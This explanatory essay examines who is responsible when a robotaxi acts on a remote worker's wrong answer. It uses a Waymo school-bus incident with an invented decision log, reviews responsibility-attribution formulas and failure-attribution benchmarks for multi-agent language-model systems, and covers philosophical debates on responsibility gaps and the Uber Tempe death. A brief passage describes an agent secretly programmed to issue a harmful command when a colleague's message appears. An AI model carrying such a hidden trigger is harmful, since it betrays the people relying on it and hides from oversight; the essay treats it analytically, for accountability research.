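| Approximate time | About 7:55 a.m., 12 January 2026 | Public | Which incident is this? |
| Synchronised times | Question sent 7:55:10.0; on screen 7:55:12.4; answer sent 7:55:17.9; answer received 7:55:18.1; command to move 7:55:18.4 | Hypothetical | Did the answer arrive before the car committed itself to moving? |
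| Images sent | Front camera video; a passing car hides the stop arms for two seconds | Hypothetical | Could the worker see that the signals were active? |
| Software's classification | School bus with active signals, 80% confidence | Hypothetical | Did the car set aside good evidence of its own? |
| Question | "is this a school bus with active signals?" | Public | What did the worker have to judge? |
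| Options offered | Yes, No, Unsure | Hypothetical | Could the worker express doubt? |
| Answer | "No" | Public | Did the worker supply a false fact? |
| Worker's location | Novi, Michigan | Public | Which centre handled the request? |
| Worker's code and certification | Agent 4471, certified for school bus questions | Hypothetical | Did Waymo send the question to a qualified person? |
| System | Waymo's fifth-generation ADS | Public | Did the December recall cover this type of system? |
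| Software release | Release 118, with the recall update | Hypothetical | Could the fault behind the recall have played a part? |
| Acceptance check | Accepted, because one "No" is enough to release the car | Hypothetical | Did the ADS weigh the answer or simply follow it? |
| Plan without an answer | Keep waiting, then ask a second worker | Hypothetical | Did the answer make a difference? |
| Resulting motion | Drove past the bus with its stop arms still out | Public | What did the decision lead to? |

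In these invented entries, the worker had 5.5 seconds to look and could see the stop arms for most of that time. The worker wrongly answered "No", and without that answer the car would have waited. The rule that let one "No" outweigh the software's own 80% confidence also contributed, so investigators would have good reason to examine both the answer and the rule.

Changing one entry could reverse part of that conclusion. If the ADS had issued the command to move at 7:55:17.5, before the worker answered, the worker would still have been wrong, but the answer could not have caused the car to set off. At most, a correct answer might have stopped it again. If the stop arms and lights were hidden the whole time and "Unsure" was not an option, the main fault would lie with the design of the exchange.

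The times have to be accurate enough to support these comparisons. The car can use one clock to record the answer's arrival and the command to move, so their order should be reliable. Matching the car's images to what was on the worker's screen involves two clocks, and if they differ by a second, an investigator might wrongly conclude that the worker answered before a stop arm came into view. The record should therefore state how far apart the clocks could have been.

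The "plan without an answer" is also only a forecast, since the car might have changed its plan as the scene changed. Engineers could test it by replaying the exchange in simulation without the worker's reply. This should work fairly well for the first moments in Austin, because the car was standing still and had not yet influenced what others did.

Even a complete record might not show why the worker answered "No", but recording a separate answer for each of the question's two conditions would capture part of the reason.

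### Keeping the record honest

Waymo's systems would produce nearly all the hypothetical entries, so outsiders would depend on Waymo to keep them accurately. Brandes describes a 2026 result by Zhao and colleagues that a record written only by the party under audit cannot establish that nothing is missing. The best remedy is a second record that the company doesn't control. The school bus in Austin had several outside cameras, including some on its stop arms, and the NTSB's evidence included video. Such cameras can show when a car moved and whether the arms were out, but not what happened at the remote assistant's desk in Michigan.

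Tampering is a realistic concern. In a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, which Brandes summarises, some respondents described colleagues falsifying records. In one account, people changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. Still, most respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organisation thought the change was positive.

A company could make its records harder to alter undetected by numbering every exchange and sending a regulator a daily hash of the records. If someone later changed a "No" to a "Yes", the hash would no longer match, and a deleted exchange would leave a gap in the numbers. The remote worker's computer and the car could also sign their entries with separate keys, as buyers and shopping agents do under AP2. These measures would not expose an entry that was false from the start or an exchange that never received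 a number, so regulators would still need to compare samples of the records with outside evidence.

A sensible rule would keep video for several months, or longer once somebody reports an incident, and the other fields for three years. The video period shouldn't be too short, because complaints and official requests can arrive months later. Companies might object to the cost of storing everything for three years, and video would take up nearly all of the space. If a fleet drives four million miles a week and workers answer one request every ten miles, it produces 400,000 exchanges a week. At 80 megabytes of video per exchange, that is 32 terabytes a week, or about 5,000 terabytes over three years. The other fields might take two kilobytes per exchange, which is less than one gigabyte a week.

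The harm to workers is harder to measure. A record detailed enough to show what a worker saw and how long they looked can also be used to monitor that worker all day. If workers expect every slow answer to count against them, they may answer faster and less carefully. However, Waymo already measures its agents' handling time and correctness. Without decision records, that monitoring would continue, and workers would mainly lose evidence in their defence, such as proof that a passing car hid the stop arms.

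Employers could store a code in place of the worker's name and let only a few people match the two after an incident. Workers should also be able to see any record used against them. These limits would not completely hide workers from their employer, since California requires companies to know who is certified for which requests, but they could stop managers from using incident records to rank workers daily.

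Keeping video also raises a privacy problem, because the most useful images may show children boarding a bus. California requires companies either to tell passengers what personal information they collect beyond what safe operation requires, or to anonymise it. Under the wording published by the California DMV, companies do not have to inform people on the pavement. A company could restrict access to the original video and blur faces in any copy it releases. Deleting the video immediately would protect the children's privacy better, but would also remove the best evidence of whether the worker could see the bus's signals.

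One solution is to keep a full record and publish a reduced one, as the EU does with moderation decisions. Brandes warns that the reduced version can lose important information, such as how to challenge the decision. A public record of the Austin exchange could leave out the images and the worker's code but keep the question, the options, the answer, the times and the acceptance rule.

Companies are most likely to claim a trade secret over the acceptance rule. A competitor could learn something from thousands of confidence scores and the exact conditions under which a car accepts advice, but much less from a sentence stating that one worker's answer can release a car from a stop. Companies could publish such descriptions and give regulators the detailed values in confidence. California already requires companies to send the state their full federal crash reports, so public redactions like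 Tesla's need not keep information from state regulators. The public version should at least show whether a person or the software was driving and whether a person's answer came before the car moved, neither of which would reveal much about how the software works.

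## Can each party's share in a decision be calculated?

Suppose investigators had a complete record of the Austin exchange, including what the car would have done without the worker's answer. They might want to express each party's share in the decision as a number, such as 60% for the worker and 40% for the software. Researchers have proposed several formulas for this, but the formulas measure different things, and a party that scores high on one can score low on another.

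### Counting the changes

Most of the formulas start from a counterfactual test, which checks whether the outcome would have been different if one party had acted otherwise. The test fails when several parties together do more than enough to produce the outcome. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, changing any single vote would not have changed the result, so by this test no voter caused the victory.

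*Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, defines a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that party. In an 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one voter's choice became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the vote had been 6–5, k would be zero and each of the six winning voters would have a degree of 1. Those six degrees add up to 6, so they can't be shares of a whole.

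The order of events can also matter. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's degree of responsibility is 0, and Suzy's is 1/2 because his rock would have broken the bottle anyway. But this result requires a model that includes whose rock hit the bottle. A simpler model that includes only who threw gives each of them 1/2.

### Modelling the Austin exchange

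A simplified model of the Austin exchange has two events, the worker saying "No" and the software accepting that the car may go. The degrees depend on how the analyst connects these events to the car's movement.

| Model | Worker | Software |
|---|---|---|
| The car moves only if the worker says "No" and the software accepts | 1 | 1 |
| Either event alone would set the car moving, and both happened | 1/2 | 1/2 |
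| Either would have been enough, but the software started the car before the answer arrived | 0 | 1/2 |
| The software accepts every answer automatically, so acceptance is not a separate event | 1 | Not in the model |

In the first model, either party could have kept the car still by acting differently. In the second, the outcome would have depended on either party only if the other had acted differently. The second system is arguably more dangerous because it has two ways to go wrong, yet both parties get a lower score than in the first.

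The last model, in which the car never checks an answer, leaves the software out of the calculation and gives the worker alone a degree of 1. This result is even stranger, because a car that never checks an answer seems worse designed than one that does. The NTSB's published facts don't establish which model is right.

Adding necessary conditions to the first model adds parties with a degree of 1. They could include the engineer who let one answer release the car, the managers who kept the cars running at school pick-up times, and even the bus driver, since the car could not have passed a stopped bus if the driver had not stopped. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that takes account of what is normal. It could exclude the bus driver, because buses normally stop for students, but someone would also have to decide whether releasing a car on a one-word answer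 was normal.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which depends on what a party knew. A party's degree of blame is roughly its average degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible, weighted by their probability. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets, and none of them knows who. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

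Suppose the worker in Novi thought there was a 10% chance that the bus's signals were active, and was sure that the car would act on the answer. In the first model, the worker's degree of blame is 0.1. Chockler and Halpern point out that what a person should have known may matter more in law. If a careful look at the video would have led the worker to put the chance at 95%, the degree of blame by that standard is 0.95. The formula works with either probability but doesn't determine which to use.

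Specialists also disagree about whether 1/(k + 1) still works under a later definition of causation by Halpern and Judea Pearl, in which the analyst may hold other events only at their actual values. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures among AI agents, argues that this leaves nothing for k to count. It instead compares the harm prevented by removing all the agents with the harm prevented by removing them one at a time. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a similar system, keeps a version of the formula based on the number of events in a joint cause. This version still gives 1/2 to each of two commands when either would have been enough.

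### Measuring how predictable the person is

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, consider 1/(k + 1) unsuitable for designing systems. It evaluates one known set of actions after the event, whereas a designer needs an average over many future cases. Their own measure depends on how well an observer could predict the final action from the automation's output alone:

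Human responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action carried out, and Y is everything the automation sensed, concluded and selected. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has none. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows Y. The score is 1 if the automation's output does not help predict the action, and 0 if it determines the action.

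Suppose software recommends removing half of all posts and keeping the rest, and a reviewer follows either recommendation 95% of the time. Removal and keeping are then equally likely, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29, which is also the reviewer's score. A reviewer who follows the software 99% of the time scores about 0.08.

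Like a rate of agreement, the score does not distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones. Suppose the software is right about 99% of posts of each kind. A careful reviewer overrules it exactly when it is wrong, while a careless one overrules it at random 1% of the time. Both score 0.08. Over 10,000 posts, the software alone would make 100 mistakes, the careful reviewer would leave none, and the careless one would leave 198 on average. If the software never made a mistake, the careful reviewer would never overrule it and would score 0.

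A reviewer who always did the opposite of what the software recommended would also score 0, because an observer could predict every action. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the person had no influence or lacked the authority to overrule the software.

Douer and Meyer prove that, under their assumptions, the score of a rational person falls as the automation gets better at telling cases apart. In their example, it drops below 20% once the automation is more than twice as good at this as the person. They argue that requiring a human in the loop does not guarantee that the human contributes much, which seems right. But a company could lower its reviewers' scores by improving its software, even if the reviewers worked as hard as before.

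The measure is hard to apply where the person informs the software, as in Austin, because the score depends on what Y includes. Suppose a car requests help only when its software is very uncertain, and always acts on the answer. If Y includes only what the software inferred before the answer arrived, the worker scores close to 1. If Y also includes the action the software selected afterwards, the worker scores 0, because that selection completely determines how the car moves.

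A single event isn't enough to calculate an average. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore proposes two other measures for investigating a past incident. The first estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and the second how reasonable the chosen action was given that information.

In their example, a system warns of a problem. The warning alone implies a 72% chance that the problem is real, while the operator's observation alone implies 1%. Combining the two gives about 8%, much closer to the operator's figure, so the operator's share of the information is 79%. Given the costs and benefits in the example, ignoring the warning is the best choice and gets the maximum reasonableness score of 1. The problem turns out to be real, so the outcome is bad. The operator contributed most of the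 information, but the decision was still entirely reasonable.

### What people did, and what they thought they did

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the average measure in two laboratory experiments, with 60 and 30 students. Participants judged from the length of a rectangle on a screen whether a factory item was defective, while a red or green light showed a classification system's result. The predicted scores assume that people combine the two sources of information perfectly.

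| Participant | System | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Less accurate | Accurate (second experiment) | 12% | 43% |
| Less accurate | Accurate, but set to flag far more items (second experiment) | 73% | 85% |

The predicted and measured scores rose and fell together across these six conditions, with a correlation of 0.98, but their values could differ widely. Less accurate participants with an accurate system had nearly four times the predicted score because they trusted their own judgement too much. They would have made better decisions by ignoring the rectangles and copying the light. A higher human score can therefore go with worse decisions, so a regulator who set a minimum score might make a system less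 safe.

Participants' ratings of their own responsibility also correlated closely with their measured scores (0.94). But the ratings came from three statements about how much they had used or needed the system, so they measure perceived contribution more than willingness to accept blame. Less accurate participants with an accurate system rated their own contribution at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, but gave an average of 4.3 when asked whether a person using that system "remains responsible" for the process. The questions are too different to compare exactly, but people may well think that someone can contribute little and still be responsible.

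Other research also suggests that blame depends on more than contribution. In three studies with 628 participants, Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who’s to Blame?*, found that people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, human or machine. The more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, as if there were a limited amount of blame to divide.

Survey questions can build in that kind of trade-off. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) used a slider with one team member at each end, so assigning more responsibility to one meant assigning less to the other. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants rated the driver, the car and the manufacturer separately, so they could hold all three fully responsible.

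### When one decision affects the next

An analyst who changes one decision in a sequence also has to work out how everyone would have reacted. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives the example of a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead. If the analyst moves the antidote to the wine and leaves the poison there, the victim survives, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim. The Austin analysis has the same difficulty, because changing "No" to "Yes" doesn't determine what the car would have done next.

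They also show that Chockler and Halpern's formula can give a persistent agent a lower degree. An assassin who poisons the water has a degree of 1. If the assassin would have poisoned it later after holding back the first time, the degree falls to 1/2, although the actual events are identical. Similarly, a company could lower its software's degree for one fault if a second fault would have caused the same accident. The researchers propose a definition and a family of formulas that avoid both problems. In simulations of a card game, the total change in the players' degrees from these corrections reached 50% to 112%, depending on the formula.

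A later paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), considers a simulated patient with sepsis whom a clinician and an AI treat together without success. If the clinician had overruled the AI at step 10 and given a different treatment, the estimated probability of success would have been 82%. About 45.6% of that effect comes from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the other 54.4% from changes in the patient's condition. These percentages break down how one different choice would have helped, so they do not mean that the clinician and the AI were 45.6% responsible for the failure.

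The researchers use the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to divide the first part between the clinician and the AI. The analyst adds the parties one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference each one makes. The resulting shares always add up to the total, which makes them look more like shares of responsibility.

In the Austin example, however, this method loses information because it gives the same shares in two different situations. If the car needs both the worker's "No" and the software's acceptance, the outcome changes when the analyst adds the second contribution. If either is enough, it changes when the analyst adds the first. Each party gets half in both cases. The shares also depend on how the analyst counts parties. If the car needs all the contributions and the analyst treats its perception software and planning software as separate parties, the worker's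 share falls from a half to a third, even though the incident is the same.

Even a very large set of records may not show what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose that, in comparable situations, 60% of cars drive on after a "No" and 40% after a "Yes". One car received a "No" and drove on. The chance that a "Yes" would have stopped it could be anywhere from 33% to 100%, because the records never show the same car receiving both answers at the same moment. If every car that would drive on after a "Yes" would also drive on after a "No", the chance is 33%. Triantafyllou and colleagues need an assumption of this kind to get a single figure, and they acknowledge that the data alone cannot supply it.

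Replaying the exchange with the answer changed to "Yes" would help if engineers could reproduce the software's behaviour exactly. But if the car would then have asked a second worker, the engineers would have to guess that worker's reply.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Software developers face a practical version of this problem when several AI agents work on a task together and fail. Someone has to read a long log to find the agent and the step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. A decisive error is defined as a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, and if there are several, the earliest counts as the answer.

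Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels. The researchers then tried giving a model the whole log at once, giving it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose which half of the remaining log contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

Accuracy has since improved considerably. In August 2026, *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reported 72.3% accuracy in naming the agent and 50.0% in naming the step, using a method that first narrows the log to likely candidates. Differences in test settings may make the comparison with 2025 inexact. In October, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reported the best step accuracy among the methods it compared on both parts of Who&When.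 All the methods were still much better at naming the agent than the step.

Naming the agent is easier than naming the step, partly because an agent may act many times in one log. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. On the benchmark's harder logs, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found that many predictions missed the right step by more than 30 steps. A tool that is right half the time can still save a developer time, because correcting the suggested step and rerunning the task will often show whether the suggestion was right. A car accident investigator usually can't rerun the event to check a suggestion.

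A perfect score would also have limited meaning outside debugging, because the benchmark allows only one culprit per failure. Its definition of the decisive error assumes that the later steps go correctly once that error is fixed, which is uncertain in Austin. Choosing the earliest error also shifts responsibility towards the start of the log. If a clearer question would have produced the right answer, the decisive error was the software's question rather than the worker's "No". If the log went back to the choice of operating hours, that choice might become the decisive error instead.

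Du and Chen criticise methods that name a single culprit, because harm may have several sufficient causes or may result from something that nobody did. In their tests on accidents where nobody was at fault, language models acting as judges always blamed someone, while Du and Chen's own system did not blame anyone.

### What the numbers can be used for

The formulas are most useful to system designers, who can use the counterfactual test before a car goes on the road to look for dangerous outcomes that depend on a single answer. Suppose workers wrongly answer "No" about a loading bus 1% of the time, and a "No" always releases the car. Requiring two workers to agree would reduce wrong releases from one in 100 to one in 10,000, if their mistakes were independent. But if both made the mistake, each would still have a degree of 1, so degrees calculated after an accident would not show that the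 design had become safer.

Douer and Meyer's average measure can help compare two review systems that handle similar cases. If reviewers' scores fall from 0.29 to 0.08 after a software update, their actions have become easier to predict from the software's output. Managers could then plant mistakes to find out whether the software had improved or the reviewers had stopped checking it. The measure also depends on behaviour being stable over the period. The testers in Anthropic's experiment became much less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on, so one score for a whole session would describe neither its start nor its end well.

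None of these measures can assign blame by itself, because an innocent party can have the highest possible degree. Du and Chen describe an insider who programs an agent to issue a harmful command whenever a particular colleague's message appears, and to behave properly otherwise. The colleague's harmless message then determines whether the agent issues the command, so an accurate replay gives the colleague a degree of 1.

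To prevent such results, Audita finds a party culpable only if it breached a duty and the breach affected the outcome. Du and Chen intend its findings as evidence for human and legal judgement, not a replacement for it. People still have to specify the duties. The worker in Novi who answered "No" would have breached a duty to answer correctly, but may have fulfilled a duty to look carefully.

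## Is anyone responsible when neither person nor machine clearly acted?

Suppose the Waymo car in Austin had hit a child. If the worker in Novi had looked carefully and still answered wrongly, it might be unfair to blame them. The engineers could say they never foresaw that particular exchange, and punishing the car would make no sense. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where harm occurs but no person seems to meet the usual conditions for being responsible. They disagree about whether such gaps exist.

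### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) argues that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have suitable alternatives. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets these conditions. The manufacturer specifies how the machine behaves, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine doesn't behave as specified, the manufacturer is responsible instead.

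Learning machines make it harder to hold a programmer or operator responsible. A programmer can find and correct a mistake in a program written line by line, but can't read what a neural network has learned and can only test how it behaves. If the machine also keeps learning while in use, some errors are unavoidable. The operator may be unable to supervise the machine because it acts too fast or on too much information for a person to follow. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face cases in which nobody is responsible for what they do.

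One of Matthias's examples is close to remote assistance. A NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. A sandstorm spoils the view, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that neither the technician nor anyone else is responsible, and that society bears the cost. But this vehicle doesn't learn, and he treats its loss as an ordinary accident. The new kind of responsibility gap appears only in his second version, where the vehicle chooses its own route using what it has learned on Mars. So a poor view and a late signal can excuse a remote worker even when the machine doesn't learn.

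The argument applies only partly to the Austin exchange. Engineers may not be able to predict how a neural network will classify a particular bus, but they could easily predict that workers would sometimes give wrong answers. People at Waymo also wrote or approved the rule for what the car would do with an answer.

### The problem of many hands

Responsibility can also be hard to assign when many people contributed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, when he wrote about government decisions that pass through many officials. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to software, which teams often build from parts that other teams wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who is responsible when it fails.

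The problem can arise even when no one is careless. In an invented example, the designer of a remote worker's screen knows that workers sometimes make mistakes, but has been told that the car checks their answers. The engineer who programs the car to accept answers has been told that a second worker reviews the difficult ones. The worker has been told that the car will stop if anything is in its way. Each belief is reasonable, but all three are false, and the car hits someone. None of the three seems very blameworthy. Their employer has a much weaker excuse, because it should have made someone responsible for checking that the parts worked together.

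The Austin exchange looks more like this example than like the learning vehicle on Mars. Responsibility is hard to assign mainly because several people shaped a short exchange, and the public doesn't know what each of them knew.

### Four different gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021), the authors argue that Matthias described only one of several problems. They distinguish four, and remote assistance can contribute to most of them:

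| Gap | What is missing | Can remote assistance open it? |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone it would be fair to blame | Yes, if everyone who contributed has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain to each other what they did and why | Yes, if workers don't know how the car uses their answers |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | Not by itself in a private company |
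| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able to fulfil it | Yes, if workers and engineers each expect the other to catch mistakes |

The third gap concerns politicians, civil servants and others with a public function. A private robotaxi company's use of remote workers isn't enough to create this gap, but a city that ran its own robotaxis might be unable to explain why one of them had blocked an ambulance. A regulator could have a similar problem if it licensed a service without learning how the service used remote workers.

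The gap in active responsibility may be the easiest to overlook, because it can exist for years before anyone is hurt. A worker who thinks of the job as labelling pictures may not feel responsible for what the car does next. Better records would help close the gap in moral accountability, but they would not give that worker more time or a better view.

### Why critics doubt the gap

*Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022) asks defenders of responsibility gaps to specify when one occurs. Königs imagines an engineer who sends out a highly autonomous vehicle without trying to reduce its risks. She can't predict what it will do, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame because she was negligent. Unpredictable software therefore doesn't excuse people who were careless or meant to cause harm. A gap could arise only where everyone took proper care, and Königs thinks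 its defenders have not explained how the machine's autonomy would remove responsibility even then.

He does not rule such gaps out, but he doubts they would matter much. A common worry is that people who can't fairly be blamed will stop taking care. He answers that careless people could still face blame, punishment and demands for compensation, so they would still have reason to be careful.

This answer is good, but as he makes clear, it covers only the penalties people could justly face, not those they actually face. A manager who knows that no record shows who set the workers' time limit has little reason to fear a penalty, no matter how much that manager is to blame.

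In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne objects that it makes no sense to accept that a responsibility gap exists and be indifferent to it. The disagreement is partly about words, because Königs says in a footnote that if "gap" means a problematic absence of responsibility, he is claiming that there are no gaps.

Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* goes further, denying that technology creates a gap at all. It argues that our practices of holding responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technologies. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) hold that some harms are blameless and that designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the others. In their view, the real question is whether the machine's level of risk was morally acceptable. Matthias himself later told The Irish Times (2023) that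 closing the gap means tackling powerful companies such as Google and Apple.

According to Maximilian Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024), the difficulty is that too many people are responsible. Kiener starts from a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver can't just call it bad luck. He still owes the family an explanation, because he caused a kind of harm that every driver has a duty to guard against. Kiener applies the same two conditions to AI, so everyone who contributed to a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, even if they did nothing wrong and no matter how many others contributed.

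By this standard, the worker in Novi, the people who wrote the question and those who approved the rule for handling replies would all have to answer for an injury in Austin if each had contributed to it. The worker might have nothing to answer for if the car had set off before the "No" arrived. Kiener's view explains well why a company can't just call an accident nobody's fault and say no more. It is less useful for deciding whom to discipline, because people can have to answer for an injury even if they did everything right.

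### Four seconds and one camera view

The case is harder for both sides when the remote worker has almost no chance of answering correctly. Suppose a robotaxi stops at a crossing and sends a worker the question "Is the crossing clear?" The worker has one camera view and four seconds to answer "yes" or "no". A parked van hides part of the pavement. The worker sees nobody and answers "yes", and the car drives off and hits a child who was behind the van.

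Under Matthias's conditions, the worker has a strong excuse. The worker did not know the child was there and could not look behind the van. Answering "no" would have been safer, but four seconds may be too little time to notice that the van was hiding anything. The engineers had never seen this crossing and could not have predicted the exchange. It can look as though nobody is responsible.

However, somebody chose the four seconds, the single camera and the two possible answers, so the limits that excuse the worker are also evidence against the people who designed the job. They didn't need to foresee this child, only to know that parked vehicles hide pedestrians, as every driver does. If they never tested how often workers missed something, they were careless, and on Königs's view there is no responsibility gap.

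The result changes if the company took proper care. Suppose it had compared one camera with four and found that extra views led to more mistakes, had given workers all the time they wanted, and had added an "unsure" button. Suppose also that the worker looked for ten seconds and reasonably took the van's shadow for an empty pavement. Then nobody may be to blame. But the cause is a badly parked van and an honest mistake that a human driver could also have made, so it isn't clear that the car's autonomy has removed anybody's responsibility.

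Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute to Simpson and Müller a similar comparison with bridges, which sometimes collapse although nobody was culpable. Society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers and courts know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas the standard for AI is still disputed. The reply applies strongly to remote assistance, for which no federal standard sets even a maximum transmission delay. Until there is a standard, a company can say it took reasonable care, and nobody can easily show otherwise.

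The critics have the better argument about blame, because in most realistic versions of the case somebody had time to design the exchange better. But an outsider may be unable to tell a careless company from a careful one if neither kept its test results or the picture on the worker's screen. Someone can be responsible even when nobody can find out who, though to the child's family this might seem no different from nobody being responsible. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the usual concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

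The "unsure" button could also be misused. It gives the worker a real alternative, so it makes the worker more responsible for a wrong "yes". A company could add the button, penalise workers who press it often, and then blame them for not pressing it.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator absorbs the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone puts too much blame on one person, whereas a responsibility gap leaves nobody to blame. Both can occur after the same accident if the operator takes the blame and nobody asks about the designers.

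Remote workers seem exposed to this. An answer such as "No" is easy to find and plainly wrong, while a rule about how much weight the software gives to answers is hard to find and harder to judge. The public facts about Austin include the worker's answer and the town they worked in, but not Waymo's rule for accepting that answer. But the public rarely sees remote workers and doesn't know their names, so strangers may direct their anger at the company instead. The worker may face greater danger inside the company, where managers know who answered.

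### The death in Tempe

The best-known test of these ideas is the death of Elaine Herzberg. An Uber test car struck her on the night of 18 March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and a safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. Unlike a remote worker, she had a direct view of the road, a brake pedal and a duty to watch continuously.

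The NTSB published its findings in November 2019. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before the software could respond to an emergency, to avoid false alarms. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the software drove. Vasquez had been looking down at a personal phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

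The NTSB gave the probable cause of the Uber crash as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software. It also listed contributing factors at Uber, including poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and too little protection against the inattention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and its managers rarely checked the recordings of what operators were doing. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

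Prosecutors charged the operator, Vasquez, but no Uber engineer or manager. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber as a company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, and Arizona suspended the company's testing.

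Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think it is too simple to treat the operator as the one in control. Uber chose to test features that were not yet safe on public roads, and Arizona's authorities allowed it because they wanted to attract technology companies. They argue that Uber and the authorities share some moral culpability and owe Herzberg's relatives and the public an explanation.

Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. She could have prevented the death by watching the road, so she had more than a little control, and it isn't unfair to blame her for looking at a phone. But people predictably become inattentive when they spend long periods watching a machine that rarely fails, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed. The unfairness is mostly that others faced so few consequences.

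The Vasquez case is an uncertain guide to remote assistance. A remote worker who joins for a few seconds can't ignore the road for minutes, as Vasquez did, and has far less power to prevent a crash. Punishing that worker in the same way would be much harder to justify.

### Whom people blame

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) tested whether the public tends to blame the human, using descriptions of fatal crashes involving cars with two drivers. One driver drove, and the other had to step in if the first made a mistake. Either could be a person or a machine. In the first study, 786 Americans rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. The researchers combined the two ratings because both followed the same pattern.

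In some stories only the second driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian whom the car would otherwise have missed. Participants gave that driver a rating above 80 whether it was a person or a machine. In other stories the main driver failed to avoid a pedestrian and the second failed to step in, so both were at fault:

| Main driver | Second driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of second driver |
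|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the person more. The comparison rows show that this was mainly because they blamed the machine less. Humans got about the same blame rating whether they shared the car with a machine or another human, but machines were rated 11 to 15 points lower when their partner was human. A second study with 779 people found a similar drop when it compared shared cars with a fully autonomous one. In these experiments, the human absorbed little of the machine's blame, unlike a crumple zone, and some of that blame was assigned to no one.

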